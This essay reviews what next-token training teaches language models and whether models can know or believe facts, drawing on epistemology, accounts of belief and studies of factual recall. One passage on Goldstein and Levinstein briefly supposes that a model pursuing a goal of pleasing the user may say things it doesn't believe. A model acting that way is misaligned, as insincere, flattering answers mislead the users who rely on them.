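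Alexander's comparison with the brain is weaker. It relies on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. He calls this a very close but inexact analogue of next-token prediction and says that neuroscientists increasingly treat it as a key organizing principle. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much of the brain works this way, and other theories can explain much of the evidence. In classic versions of the theory, higher brain areas predict the present activity of lower ones rather than what comes next. The brain also learns from rewards, and people change their own sensory input by moving and looking around, whereas a network in pretraining has no influence on the text it receives.

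The point about evolution is enough to show that the objective doesn't determine the mechanism, as Herrmann and Levinstein also argued, so the argument about levels doesn't depend on the brain. Alexander goes further, writing that the inside of an AI probably looks like a world-model, "the same as yours". That doesn't follow, because training might instead produce a simple shortcut.

### A task that next-token training fails to teach

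Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task in which this happens. It uses numbered points in a path-star graph, which can be pictured as a map on which five roads leave Kigali and never meet again. The network receives a shuffled list of road segments, each written as a pair of neighbouring towns, and the name of the town where one of the roads ends. It has to write out the route from Kigali to that town. An easy method is to start at the destination and trace the road back.

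Ordinary training makes this method hard to learn. The network receives the correct route up to each position, so once it has the second town, it can find the third without using the destination, by looking for the segment that begins with the second. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works everywhere except at the first town after Kigali, where there are five possibilities. The network can therefore learn to trace a road back only from that one token, and it gets the token right only by luck until it has learned every step of the method.

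The networks learned to reproduce up to 200,000 training routes perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, they did about as well as picking a road at random, which succeeds one time in five on a five-road map. This happened with GPT-2 Large, with a smaller model of the same kind, and with Mamba, which has a different architecture. When the experimenters started a network on a random road, it almost always followed that road to the end, wherever it led, except on maps with many roads.

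Networks did far better when they learned to write the route backwards, from the destination to Kigali. Some also succeeded on the easier maps when they were trained to predict the whole route without being given any of it, but this training was too hard on most maps.

Later work has found several ways around the failure. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that standard left-to-right networks can represent the solution, and that it was still an open question whether ordinary training could find it. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept the ordinary objective but inserted a later point on the route into the training text as a subgoal. The model could then complete longer routes, even when it generated the subgoals itself. Other papers changed the objective. The networks in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) learned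 the task by predicting several tokens ahead. Those in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also predicted their own next internal state, and solved close to 100% of the maps.

The failure therefore depends on both the objective and how the training text presents the problem, and it may not be limited to maps. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the argument to simple creative tasks, such as naming two siblings and then their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first, but a network trained on next tokens tends to learn to guess the second sibling from the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar makes models worse at planning stories. However, the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) cites evidence that large models plan ahead internally, even though they produce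 one token at a time.

### A theorem in its favour

Cao and Vempala proved in December 2025 that next-token training can, in principle, teach a network about much longer stretches of text. Their theorem is about testers, which are programs of limited size that take a text and its next k tokens as input and output yes or no. A tester might check whether a step in a calculation is correct. A model is ε-indistinguishable from its training text if, for every tester of the given size, the rates of yes outputs for the model's continuations and for the real ones differ by at most ε.

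The procedure is to train a network to the lowest next-token loss that its size allows, then do the same with a slightly larger network. If the larger one lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k, the smaller one is already ε-indistinguishable. Otherwise, one continues with larger networks. Two sizes are enough with a probability of at least 0.9. For a window of k = 50 tokens and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.00005 nats per token.

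The proof uses any tester that can tell the model's text from real text to improve the model. Reducing the probability of the passages the tester identifies as the model's lowers the next-token loss by an amount that depends on how well the tester does. A slightly larger network could include this correction, so if making the network larger hardly lowers the loss, no such tester exists. The required network size grows only polynomially with the window, the tester's size and 1/ε, and doesn't depend on the length of the document.

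This is compatible with the path-star result. The theorem assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss over the whole distribution, and Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks still had a high loss on the first town of new routes. A tester that checked whether each route ended in the right place would have detected the failure. The proof also covers only recurrent networks, which carry information forward in a fixed-size memory, while most current models are transformers.

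The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a model's statements will be true. If one in ten sentences in the training text puts Tanzania south of Rwanda, a model whose output is indistinguishable from that text will make the same mistake about as often. But the theorem does make it hard to argue that predicting one token at a time can only teach a network about neighbouring words. The objective alone isn't enough to tell whether a model's mechanism is shallow or sophisticated.

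### What the probabilities mean after post-training

A base model's probability of 0.92 for "Bur" is an estimate of how existing text continues, but post-training gives the number a different meaning.

Preference training often rewards a model for answers that people prefer while penalising it for moving too far from the earlier version. The distribution that best balances the two has a known form:

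new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and "∝" means that the results are then rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the old model gives "Burundi" a probability of 0.9 and "Tanzania" 0.1, and the rewards are 1 and 0. If β is 0.5, the odds in favour of "Burundi" rise from 9 to 1 to about 66 to 1, a probability of 0.985. If β is 0.1, they rise to about 198,000 to 1. Both figures combine the old estimate with the raters' approval, so neither is an estimate of how often people write "Burundi".

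Reinforcement learning on checkable results goes further, because it favours tokens from successful attempts rather than from existing text. In *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, McGoldrick (2026) compares two chess programs. One has studied grandmasters' games and predicts the move a grandmaster would make. The other has explored every possible game and chooses the move most likely to win. It would be strange to call the second a "next-move predictor". No language model has explored its options so thoroughly, and reinforcement learning normally starts from a network already trained on human writing, so real systems are somewhere between the two programs.

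Shanahan replied in advance to arguments of this kind. He says that a fine-tuned model is still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, though a "slightly skewed" one. His example is Boris Frump, an imaginary politician whom people love and hate in equal numbers. Given "Boris Frump is a", a raw model might be equally likely to continue with a compliment or a crude insult. If raters favour neutral answers, the fine-tuned model might continue with "a well-known politician" instead. Shanahan thinks the user is still asking which words are likely to come next, but only among words that raters would approve of. He adds that one can think of the fine-tuned model as a raw model whose training text included many extra passages written by the raters.

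The formula above supports him when the penalty is strong, because the new distribution is a reweighted version of the old one. But the skew needn't be slight. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo before and after preference training on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, news and conversations with assistants. The preference-trained versions were consistently worse at predicting the text, even the conversations, and they still did worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on the same collections. This partly answers a question that *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) had listed as open, which is how far one can recover the original distribution after such training.

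The same models had become very good at predicting their own text. When continuing it, they gave the most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. In 100 answers to one question about programming languages, long phrases recurred word for word in the same order, as if the answers shared an outline. These models predate the widespread use of reinforcement learning on checkable results, so the effects may differ in size in current models.

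"Slightly skewed" is a fair description of Boris Frump's chatbot, but it doesn't seem right for a model that developers have trained heavily on its own attempts. A model of human text ought to be good at predicting human text, and this training rewards something else. Shanahan's suggestion about extra passages doesn't help much, because those passages would be the model's own successful attempts, which no person wrote. Calling it a model of that collection wouldn't distinguish it from Alice, since every source of text is a perfect model of its own output.

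Shanahan's thought experiment also counts against him here. He imagines countless raters training a network from scratch, at first by approving any random string that contains a meaningful fragment. After an enormous time, the network would have abilities comparable to a conventionally trained model's. He concludes that the nature of the final product matters more than how it was made. By that standard, a network that mainly writes solutions that pass a check and predicts human writing badly isn't mainly a model of human writing, even if it began as one.

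He could still rely on his other premise, since the answer key belongs to the training program and the bare model has no way to check where Burundi is once its weights are fixed. But the correct answer now affects training, which it didn't do in pretraining. If the training program marks "Burundi" as right, it will reinforce that answer even if most sentences in the pretraining text had "Tanzania", as long as the model sometimes tries it.

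### Parrots and autocomplete

People often use "stochastic parrot", another common name for language models, as if it meant the same as "next-token predictor". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the term in 2021. As Lin explains, they used it in a broad critique of the size of models, the sources of their data and the harms of human-like synthetic text. The claim that models stitch words together without reference to meaning was only one part of that critique.

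The claim that language models are parrots is about meaning, and it neither implies nor follows from the fact that they predict tokens. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that real parrots mimic sounds and don't predict words. A parrot that squawks "Burundi!" whenever it hears "south of Rwanda" doesn't assign probabilities to other continuations. And a system that predicts words might, at least in principle, do so by using their meanings. Someone who thinks that models are parrots therefore needs a separate argument about meaning.

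Lin's 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus* treats both slogans as versions of one misconception, the first of six. He thinks each misconception contains some truth but blurs at least one of four distinctions: between pretraining and the deployed system, between a distribution and a sample from it, between kinds of memory, and between competence at tasks and agency. "Just a next-token predictor" is partly true because developers train base models to predict the next token, but that objective doesn't fully describe what a deployed system can do. Lin recommends that anyone making a claim about abilities state the tools, the surrounding software and the sampling method.

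Lin's main example is GeneGPT, which connected OpenAI's Codex model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin also finds the misconception in the Association for Psychological Science's policy, which warns authors that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". His criticism seems a little harsh, since language models can produce such content and the association doesn't claim that they always do.

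Lin writes that current models are next-token predictors "at the mechanistic level". This is true if he means the training method and the form of the output, but it could suggest that researchers already know how the network chooses its probabilities. His distinction between the objective and the deployed system also leaves out the bare model, which is the subject of Shanahan's argument. GeneGPT did well because it could look up the answers, so its score is little evidence of what Codex had learned about genes. Similarly, if a chatbot finds Burundi on an online map, that shows that the whole system can answer the question. Researchers need to examine the network without the map to find out what information about Burundi it contains.

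## What it takes to know or believe a fact

Even if researchers find information in a network about where Burundi is, whether the model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda depends on what knowledge is, and philosophers disagree about that. Nearly all accept that nobody can know something false, and most think that knowing something involves believing it. But a belief can be true by luck. If Bob picks "Burundi" because he likes the sound of it and talks himself into believing it, few people would say he knows. The main accounts of knowledge differ over what he is missing.

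### Justified true belief and Gettier's problem

The traditional answer is that Bob lacks justification, meaning a good reason for his belief. On this account, Bob knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda if it is true, he believes it, and he has a good reason to believe it, such as having seen it in an atlas. Plato considered and rejected a definition of this kind in the *Theaetetus*, and A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm defended versions of it in the 1950s.

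Edmund Gettier argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) that these three conditions aren't enough for knowledge. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

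Bob would be in a similar position if a printer had placed the country names in his atlas at random, and "Rwanda" and "Burundi" had happened to land in the right places. A language model would be too if its only source on the subject was spam pages with names filled in at random. To detect this, someone would have to trace the model's answer back to the training text, because questioning the model would not reveal it.

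It's also unclear what would count as a model's justification. Internalists think the reasons for a belief must be available to the believer. A chatbot can cite atlases and latitudes when someone asks why it said "Burundi", but it may have composed that explanation afterwards, independently of what produced the answer. Externalists think facts the believer is unaware of can justify a belief, so their accounts are easier to apply to a machine.

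### Reliability and truth-tracking

Alvin Goldman gave the best-known externalist account in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Roughly, a belief is justified if it came from a process that usually produces true beliefs, as good eyesight does and wishful thinking doesn't. If a model has beliefs at all, it might meet this condition simply by usually being right.

How often the process is right depends on how broadly we describe it, which philosophers call the generality problem. Suppose a model gets 99% of borders between countries right, 70% of borders between districts and 30% of the birthplaces of minor officials (these figures are invented). The answer "Burundi" came from a very reliable process if we describe the process as answering questions about national borders, but a much less reliable one if we describe it as completing factual sentences. More testing would make the percentages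 more precise, but we still wouldn't know which one matters.

Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 that reliability isn't enough for knowledge. His example is Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence that he has this power or that anybody could. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but BonJour thinks he is irrational to believe it. A language model would be a bit like Norman if it had no information about its own accuracy, and would be in a better position if it could tell its strong subjects from its weak ones.

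Robert Nozick dropped justification altogether in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He held that a person S knows a proposition p when four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. S believes p.
3. If p were false, S would not believe p.
4. If p were true, S would believe p.

Nozick means the fourth condition to cover slightly different situations in which p is still true, as well as the real one, so it isn't redundant. He adds that S must use the same method in the imagined situations as in the real one.

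A language model may be able to meet the third condition. Belgium administered Rwanda and Burundi as one territory, Ruanda-Urundi, until 1962. If they had become independent as a single country, Burundi would not be Rwanda's southern neighbour. Atlases and encyclopedias would have described the region differently, and a model trained on them would presumably have given a different answer. A model would not meet the condition for a sentence that people repeat whether or not it is true. It would probably fail the fourth condition if it switched its answer from "Burundi" to "Tanzania" whenever a user misspelled "Rwanda".

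On Nozick's account, Alice can know that she is sitting in her kitchen, because if she were in the garden she wouldn't believe it. But she can't know that she isn't a brain in a vat with perfect illusions of a kitchen, because if she were one, she would still believe she wasn't. So she can know something without knowing what obviously follows from it. Nozick accepted this consequence, but many philosophers regard it as a reason to reject his account.

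### Virtue, and knowledge as basic

Virtue accounts say that Bob knows a fact only if his belief is true because of some good quality of his, such as skill. Ernest Sosa compares a believer to an archer in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007). A skilful shot can hit the target by luck if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Knowledge is like a shot that hits because of the archer's skill. By this standard, a model knows the answer to a geography question only if its competence at geography explains why it answered correctly.

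In *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge as a state of belief that arises out of acts of intellectual virtue, which involve a motivation to reach the truth. A model could easily have the competence that Sosa requires without having this motivation.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a preprint, denies that models have beliefs and instead treats virtues as patterns in their output. A humble model would state its uncertainty and assert only what it could support. DeVilling distinguishes this from calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A model might assign 70% confidence to each of 50 answers and get 35 right, which is perfect calibration. But if it words every answer as "The answer is X", its users get no warning about the 15 wrong ones. This is a useful standard for honest communication, but a person who often overstates their certainty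 can still know where Burundi is.

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that nobody can analyse knowledge into belief plus other conditions, and that philosophers should instead use knowledge to explain belief and evidence. He treats knowing as the most general mental state that one can have only towards truths. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are more specific examples. Applying his account to a language model would therefore mean asking whether the model has mental states, and whether any of them is a way of seeing, remembering or otherwise being aware of a fact, rather than checking the model against a list of conditions. Those questions are hard to answer for an unfamiliar kind of system.

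### Five definitions for language models

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turned five definitions of knowledge into tests for language models. The researchers also asked people to rate informal versions of the definitions on a scale of 1 to 5, using an imaginary discovery that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. Of the 105 respondents, 50.4% called themselves philosophers and 36.2% computer scientists. In this table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" a rating of 1 or 2.

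| Definition | What a model needs in order to know a statement | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | The statement is true, and the model believes it and everything that follows from it, without contradiction | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | The statement is true, the model believes it, and there is a rationale for it | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
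| Knowledge as basic | The model's "knowledge bank" includes the statement | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue | The statement is true, and the model believes it from a cause motivated only by truthfulness | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct predictions | The model probably meets the true-belief test for the statement and for relevant things that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

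Fierro and colleagues name a wrong or misleading philosopher for several of these definitions. They credit justified true belief to Nozick and say that Gettier challenged Nozick's definition, but Gettier's paper appeared 18 years before Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations*, and Nozick's account doesn't require justification. They credit the third definition to Williamson, but their version would let a model know something false, which Williamson rules out. The 84% who disagreed with it were therefore not rejecting his view. They credit the last definition to J. L. Austin, whose essay *Other Minds* (1946) is better known for comparing "I know" with "I promise". Crispin Sartwell did defend the first definition, and Zagzebski is a fair choice for the fourth, although she doesn't require truth to be the only motive. The list has no separate definition for reliabilism or for Nozick's truth-tracking.

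Fierro and colleagues say that a model believes a statement if it gives the statement high confidence relative to alternatives, such as the same statement with "Tanzania" in place of "Burundi". This confidence is easy to measure, but the definition treats expecting a word as believing something about a country, which Shanahan rejects.

As a small demonstration, they asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, about platypuses. The model said that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. They concluded that the model fails the true-belief test for "Platypuses are mammals", because its other answers contradict that statement. It passes the justification test because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation when asked, and the prediction test because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right for most mammals.

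The true-belief test seems too strict. Many people would give the same three answers, since "mammals do not lay eggs" normally means that mammals generally don't, and nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe. The justification test is too lenient if a fluent explanation is enough to pass it, because the explanation may have played no part in the original answer. Fierro and colleagues also suggest tracing the belief to training text that clearly states the fact, which would be better evidence of where the answer came from.

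The survey also asked about language models directly. Among the philosophers, 54% said that current models don't have knowledge and 11% said that they do. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. More respondents said that models could have knowledge in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists). Few objected to non-human knowledge in general (22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists), so most of the philosophers who said no were probably objecting to something about language models in particular. The respondents were two small groups of volunteers, recruited mostly through mailing lists, who answered in 2024 or earlier.

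### Three accounts of belief

Most of these accounts of knowledge require belief, so a sceptic who denies that models believe anything can also deny that they know anything on those accounts. There are three main accounts of what belief is.

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think that believing something means having an inner state that represents it and has the right effects on thought and behaviour. On this view, a language model believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda only if it has an inner state that represents this fact and uses that state to answer questions.

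Dispositionalists think that believing something means being disposed to act in certain ways. If Bob believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, he will drive south from Kigali to get there, answer "Burundi" when a quiz question asks for Rwanda's southern neighbor, and correct a friend who says otherwise. On this view, nothing inside him has to correspond to this particular belief. Eric Schwitzgebel also includes dispositions to think and feel, such as surprise at a map that puts Burundi in the north. A chatbot shares Bob's dispositions to say things but not his disposition to drive, and nobody knows whether it is disposed to feel anything.

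Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Dennett (whose intentional stance Shanahan borrows), think that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's more precise 2025 definition, quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026), is that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Interpretationists therefore attribute beliefs and desires together. For example, Bob's belief about Burundi gives no reason to expect him to drive south unless he also wants to go there.

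*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies such accounts to language agents, which are language models inside software that stores plans and memories as text. It concludes that these agents have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of accounts. Psychofunctionalism may be an exception, because it defines belief by its role in human thinking, as described by cognitive science. On this view, a machine that behaved just as we do could still lack beliefs if its internal workings were too different from ours.

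### From right answers to beliefs

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that philosophers should start with what anyone can observe, such as that ChatGPT understands and correctly answers a question about the capital of France. They add that if something regularly answers a range of questions about a subject correctly, it knows things about that subject, and that it believes whatever it knows. They then link answering to acting, and acting to intentions, goals and reasoning, and conclude that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents.

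Cappelen and Dever treat answering questions as evidence of having a mind, not as the same thing as having one. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, although he might be innocent. They make a similar point about an imaginary user, Adam, who accepts that Claude answered his question about Spain's capital but denies that it knew the answer. Teachers set exams because right answers are evidence of knowledge, and Cappelen and Dever think that refusing to apply this standard to Claude without a reason is special pleading.

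Sceptics do have a reason to discount some right answers, because an answer is good evidence of knowledge only if a model without the knowledge would be unlikely to give it. Jones's knife is strong evidence because innocent people rarely stand over corpses with knives, but it would be weak evidence on a film set. Suppose a model with the knowledge would say "Burundi" 99% of the time, and a model that had learned only the familiar sentence would say it 95% of the time. The answer then multiplies the odds that the model knows by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. If the figures for an unfamiliar question about driving from Kigali are 90% and 20%, a right answer multiplies the odds by 4.5. Cappelen and Dever's argument is therefore stronger for a wide range of unusual questions than for their example of the capital of France.

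*Are language models rational?* (2024) describes the same step from knowledge to belief as the easiest way to argue that models have beliefs. But if knowing requires believing, someone confident that models have no beliefs will conclude that models know nothing.

A few philosophers would deny that knowing a fact requires believing it. In 1966, Colin Radford described a man who thinks he is guessing dates in English history but gets many right, because he learned them long ago and has forgotten doing so. Radford thought the man knew the dates without believing his answers. If that's right, a model might know where Burundi is without having a belief about its location, although Radford's example depends on the man having learned the dates in the ordinary way.

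### Looking for beliefs inside

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), take the opposite route to Cappelen and Dever. They begin with existing theories and check whether models meet their conditions. They consider five conditions for an inner state to represent the world:

- It carries information about the world, as smoke does about fire.
- It affects what the system does.
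- It takes part in recognisable reasoning.
- Its structure mirrors what it represents, as a map's does.
- It came from a selective process such as evolution or training.

They argue that language models have states that meet all five, but they are less sure about belief. Nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and small changes in a prompt's wording can change what a model does. They call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Software agents that plan and debug code over many steps are better evidence of goals than a single answer, but users set those goals, and each session usually starts without memories of earlier ones.

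Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of instability. Each conversation might be a separate agent with its own beliefs, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied answers. But the first reply would make beliefs less useful for predicting what a chatbot will say in a later conversation. The second implies that a model may say things it doesn't believe, which would make its answers weaker evidence of its beliefs.

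Cappelen and Dever raise a different objection to any search for beliefs inside a network. If a pattern of neurons shaped like Argentina fired whenever someone thought about Aristotle, it wouldn't show that the person was thinking about Argentina. Researchers who find a pattern that correlates with Burundi likewise still need an argument that the pattern is about Burundi. Showing that it meets several of the five conditions at once would be such an argument, since the Argentina shape presumably doesn't carry information about Argentina or help anyone reason about it.

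### Prediction and quasi-belief

Goldstein and Lederman's definition avoids this problem, because an interpretationist doesn't need to find any particular state inside the system. That also makes the definition vulnerable to a 1981 example from Ned Block, who imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next one. We could predict the machine's replies very well by supposing that it was rational and had beliefs, yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. An interpretationist can answer that there are too many possible conversations for such a machine to exist, or can accept that it would have beliefs. The example at least shows that the definition makes the mechanism behind the replies irrelevant to whether a system has beliefs, and Shanahan's readers often care most about that mechanism.

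In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a way to use the interpretationist's method without accepting the interpretationist's theory of belief. He says a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, and he leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. People can then discuss what a chatbot quasi-believes about Burundi without first agreeing whether it has a mind. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he similarly notes that saying AI systems have models or goals is less controversial than saying they have beliefs.

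Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. The distinction may not matter to someone who wants to predict the model's next answer. But if knowledge requires belief, showing that a model has a true quasi-belief about Burundi isn't enough to show that it knows where Burundi is.

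### Who the believer would be

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a quiz contestant who has never heard of Burundi. When asked which country is south of Rwanda, the contestant guesses "Tanzania". In a separate chat, the chatbot's usual persona answers "Burundi". The same weights produced both answers, so it isn't obvious which of the model and its two personas, if any, has a belief about the matter, or what that belief is.

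If the weights are the believer, the contestant's answer is a kind of pretence, like an actor's lines. But the philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a believer must be able to change its beliefs in response to strong evidence, and the weights stay fixed while people use the model. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can adapt within a conversation. They distinguish the weights, which store lasting information, from activations, the temporary numbers the network computes as it processes a text. A user who reports a change to the border can alter the activations but not the weights. On Helton's view, the model might then have beliefs that last as long as the conversation but no permanent ones.

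Chalmers thinks that when we talk to a language model, we are talking to a virtual entity he calls a thread, which is tied to one conversation and its memory. He doesn't think we are talking to the abstract model or the machines it runs on. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, compares the thread to an online shopping cart. Several computers around the world may store the cart, but the customer still deals with one cart that keeps its contents.

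This fits the way a chatbot remembers what a user said ten minutes ago, but it has some strange results. If a user continues a conversation from an earlier message in two different ways, one believer becomes two. A million users who ask about Rwanda at once are talking to a million believers, whose beliefs about geography all come from the same training.

Smolin and Wilder tried to make the question testable. They had a model reason about a case, made several copies of the conversation at that point, and compared the beliefs they inferred from each copy's answers. The inferred beliefs changed during the reasoning, so they think it can be useful to distinguish a conversation's beliefs from the base model's. The two might rarely differ on a question like which country borders Rwanda to the south, where there is little to reason about.

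Another candidate for the believer is a persona, such as the usual assistant. A persona can appear in many conversations, so it lasts longer than a thread, and one set of weights can produce several personas that disagree. On this view, the contestant and the assistant would be different believers. But Frodo is also a character with a consistent outlook, and most people think he believes things only in the story. Someone who thinks the assistant is different has to explain why its beliefs are more than part of a story the model is writing.

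### Libraries and librarians

A source can contain a fact without knowing it. Shanahan writes that if Alice said "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda", this would be a figure of speech. A reader can learn the fact from Wikipedia, but nobody thinks Wikipedia knows it as a person does. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) similarly distinguishes the knowledge that people find in a model from the model's own beliefs. According to the paper, something with beliefs should respond to new information and show some logical consistency.

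One plausible difference between having information and only containing it is the ability to use it. Wikipedia doesn't combine its articles on Rwanda and Kigali to work out which way a driver should go. A language model computes something new from its weights whenever it receives a question, so it isn't just a stored text. But a satnav also computes routes, and most people wouldn't say that it literally knows where Burundi is. The ability to use information may therefore be necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

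Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask which side of this line language models fall on. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared them to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism. They reply on the view's behalf to the possible objection that models write sentences no person has written before. A new sentence, they argue, can get its meaning from the existing text it is based on. They begin with a very simple program that continues a text using counts of short word sequences. This program can also produce new sentences, but their words mean something only because people used those words meaningfully.

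"Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?" argues that new names are a harder problem for bibliotechnism, the view that language models, like libraries, pass on content but don't create it. Suppose a user describes an unnamed hill outside Bujumbura and asks a chatbot to name it. The chatbot calls it Mount Kanyera and goes on using the name. Nobody had used that name for that hill before, so its meaning can't come from older text about the hill. A librarian could name the hill by intending to refer to it, which a library can't do because it has no intentions.

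Bibliotechnists could say that the user's description connects the name to the hill, or that the name refers to the hill only once the user accepts the name. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these additions make the view more complicated and worse at predicting what models do than the hypothesis that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They think this is evidence that models have those states only for people who give some credence to interpretationism. A representationalist could accept that the name refers to the hill and still want to know what is going on inside the model.

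### What evidence would decide

| Account | What would make the "Burundi" answer knowledge or belief | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Justified true belief | The model has good reasons for a true belief | Whether reasons it can give, or reliable text it learned from, led to the answer |
| No Gettier-style luck | The belief isn't true by accident | The origin of the answer in the training text |
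| Reliabilism (Goldman) | A reliable process produced the belief | Accuracy on similar questions, plus an argument about which questions count as similar |
| Truth-tracking (Nozick) | The belief would change if the fact were different, and survive unimportant changes | Models trained on text about a different world, and tests with reworded questions |
| Competence (Sosa) | The answer is right because of the model's skill | Whether a general ability at geography, rather than chance, produced the answer |
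| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | A motive to reach the truth led to the belief | Whether the model has motives, and whether it seeks the truth when flattery or guessing would pay better |
| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | The model is in a mental state that it can have only towards truths | No single test; a broader case that it has a mind and is aware of facts |
| Representationalism | An inner state represents the fact and guides the answers | Finding such a state, changing it and checking whether related answers change |
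| Dispositionalism | The model tends to act and speak as if the fact were true | Its behaviour across many tasks and wordings, and its feelings if the account requires them |
| Interpretationism | Treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well | Predictions about new situations, compared with those of rival explanations |

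## How models store and retrieve facts

A representationalist wants to find an inner state that represents where Burundi is and guides the model's answers. Training penalizes poor predictions, so even before anyone looks for such a state, there is reason to think that a model that predicts factual sentences well must hold some information about the facts in them.

### What a low loss proves

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The country to the south of X is Y" for 64 countries X, and that to someone ignorant of geography, each of 64 names is equally likely to be Y. If each name is a single token, a network with no information about the pairs can do no better than to give every name a probability of 1/64, for a cross-entropy loss of ln 64, or about 4.16 nats, on the name. If a trained network has an average loss of 0.1 nats, its loss is 4.06 nats lower per sentence, or about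 260 nats (375 bits) lower over all 64. The prompts don't supply this information, since nothing in the word "Rwanda" hints at Burundi, and the network didn't have it before training, so it must be in the weights.

This proves that the network encodes something about the pairs, which Shanahan accepts. But a model with a low average loss may still lack a particular fact, because the average covers all tokens and few of them are names of countries. A model can also answer some questions without stored geography, such as which country is south of North Korea.

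The calculation also does not show how the network arranges the information. The network might store a table that pairs each familiar opening phrase with its ending, or it might store an organised representation of where countries lie and use it for many kinds of sentences. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) draws a similar distinction between a massive collection of correlations and a more compact model that the network learns while compressing its training data.

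Compression gives some reason to expect a network to store facts separately from their wordings. If people state these 64 facts in 100 different wordings, a table of phrases needs 64 × 100 = 6,400 entries, while a network that separates the facts from the wordings needs only 64 + 100 = 164. But a network with billions of weights may have room for either, and the path-star networks memorised up to 200,000 routes without learning the general method. To tell which form of storage a network uses, researchers have to examine how it gets from the question to the answer.

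### From "Rwanda" to "Burundi"

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the text. It passes these hidden states through a stack of layers, each of which makes two additions to them. Attention brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the numbers at each token separately. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer computes:

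new hidden state = old hidden state + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state in the top layer. In "The country to the south of Rwanda is", the last token is "is", so whatever the network has stored about Rwanda must influence that hidden state to affect the prediction.

Mor Geva and colleagues proposed an account of how this happens in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Applied to Shanahan's sentence, it has three steps:

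1. **Enrichment:** the early layers add information about Rwanda to the hidden state at "Rwanda", such as its capital, its continent and its neighbours.
2. **Transfer:** attention carries information about the subject (Rwanda) and the relation (being the country to the south) to the last token.
3. **Extraction:** attention in later layers picks out the attribute that fits the relation, which makes "Burundi" probable.

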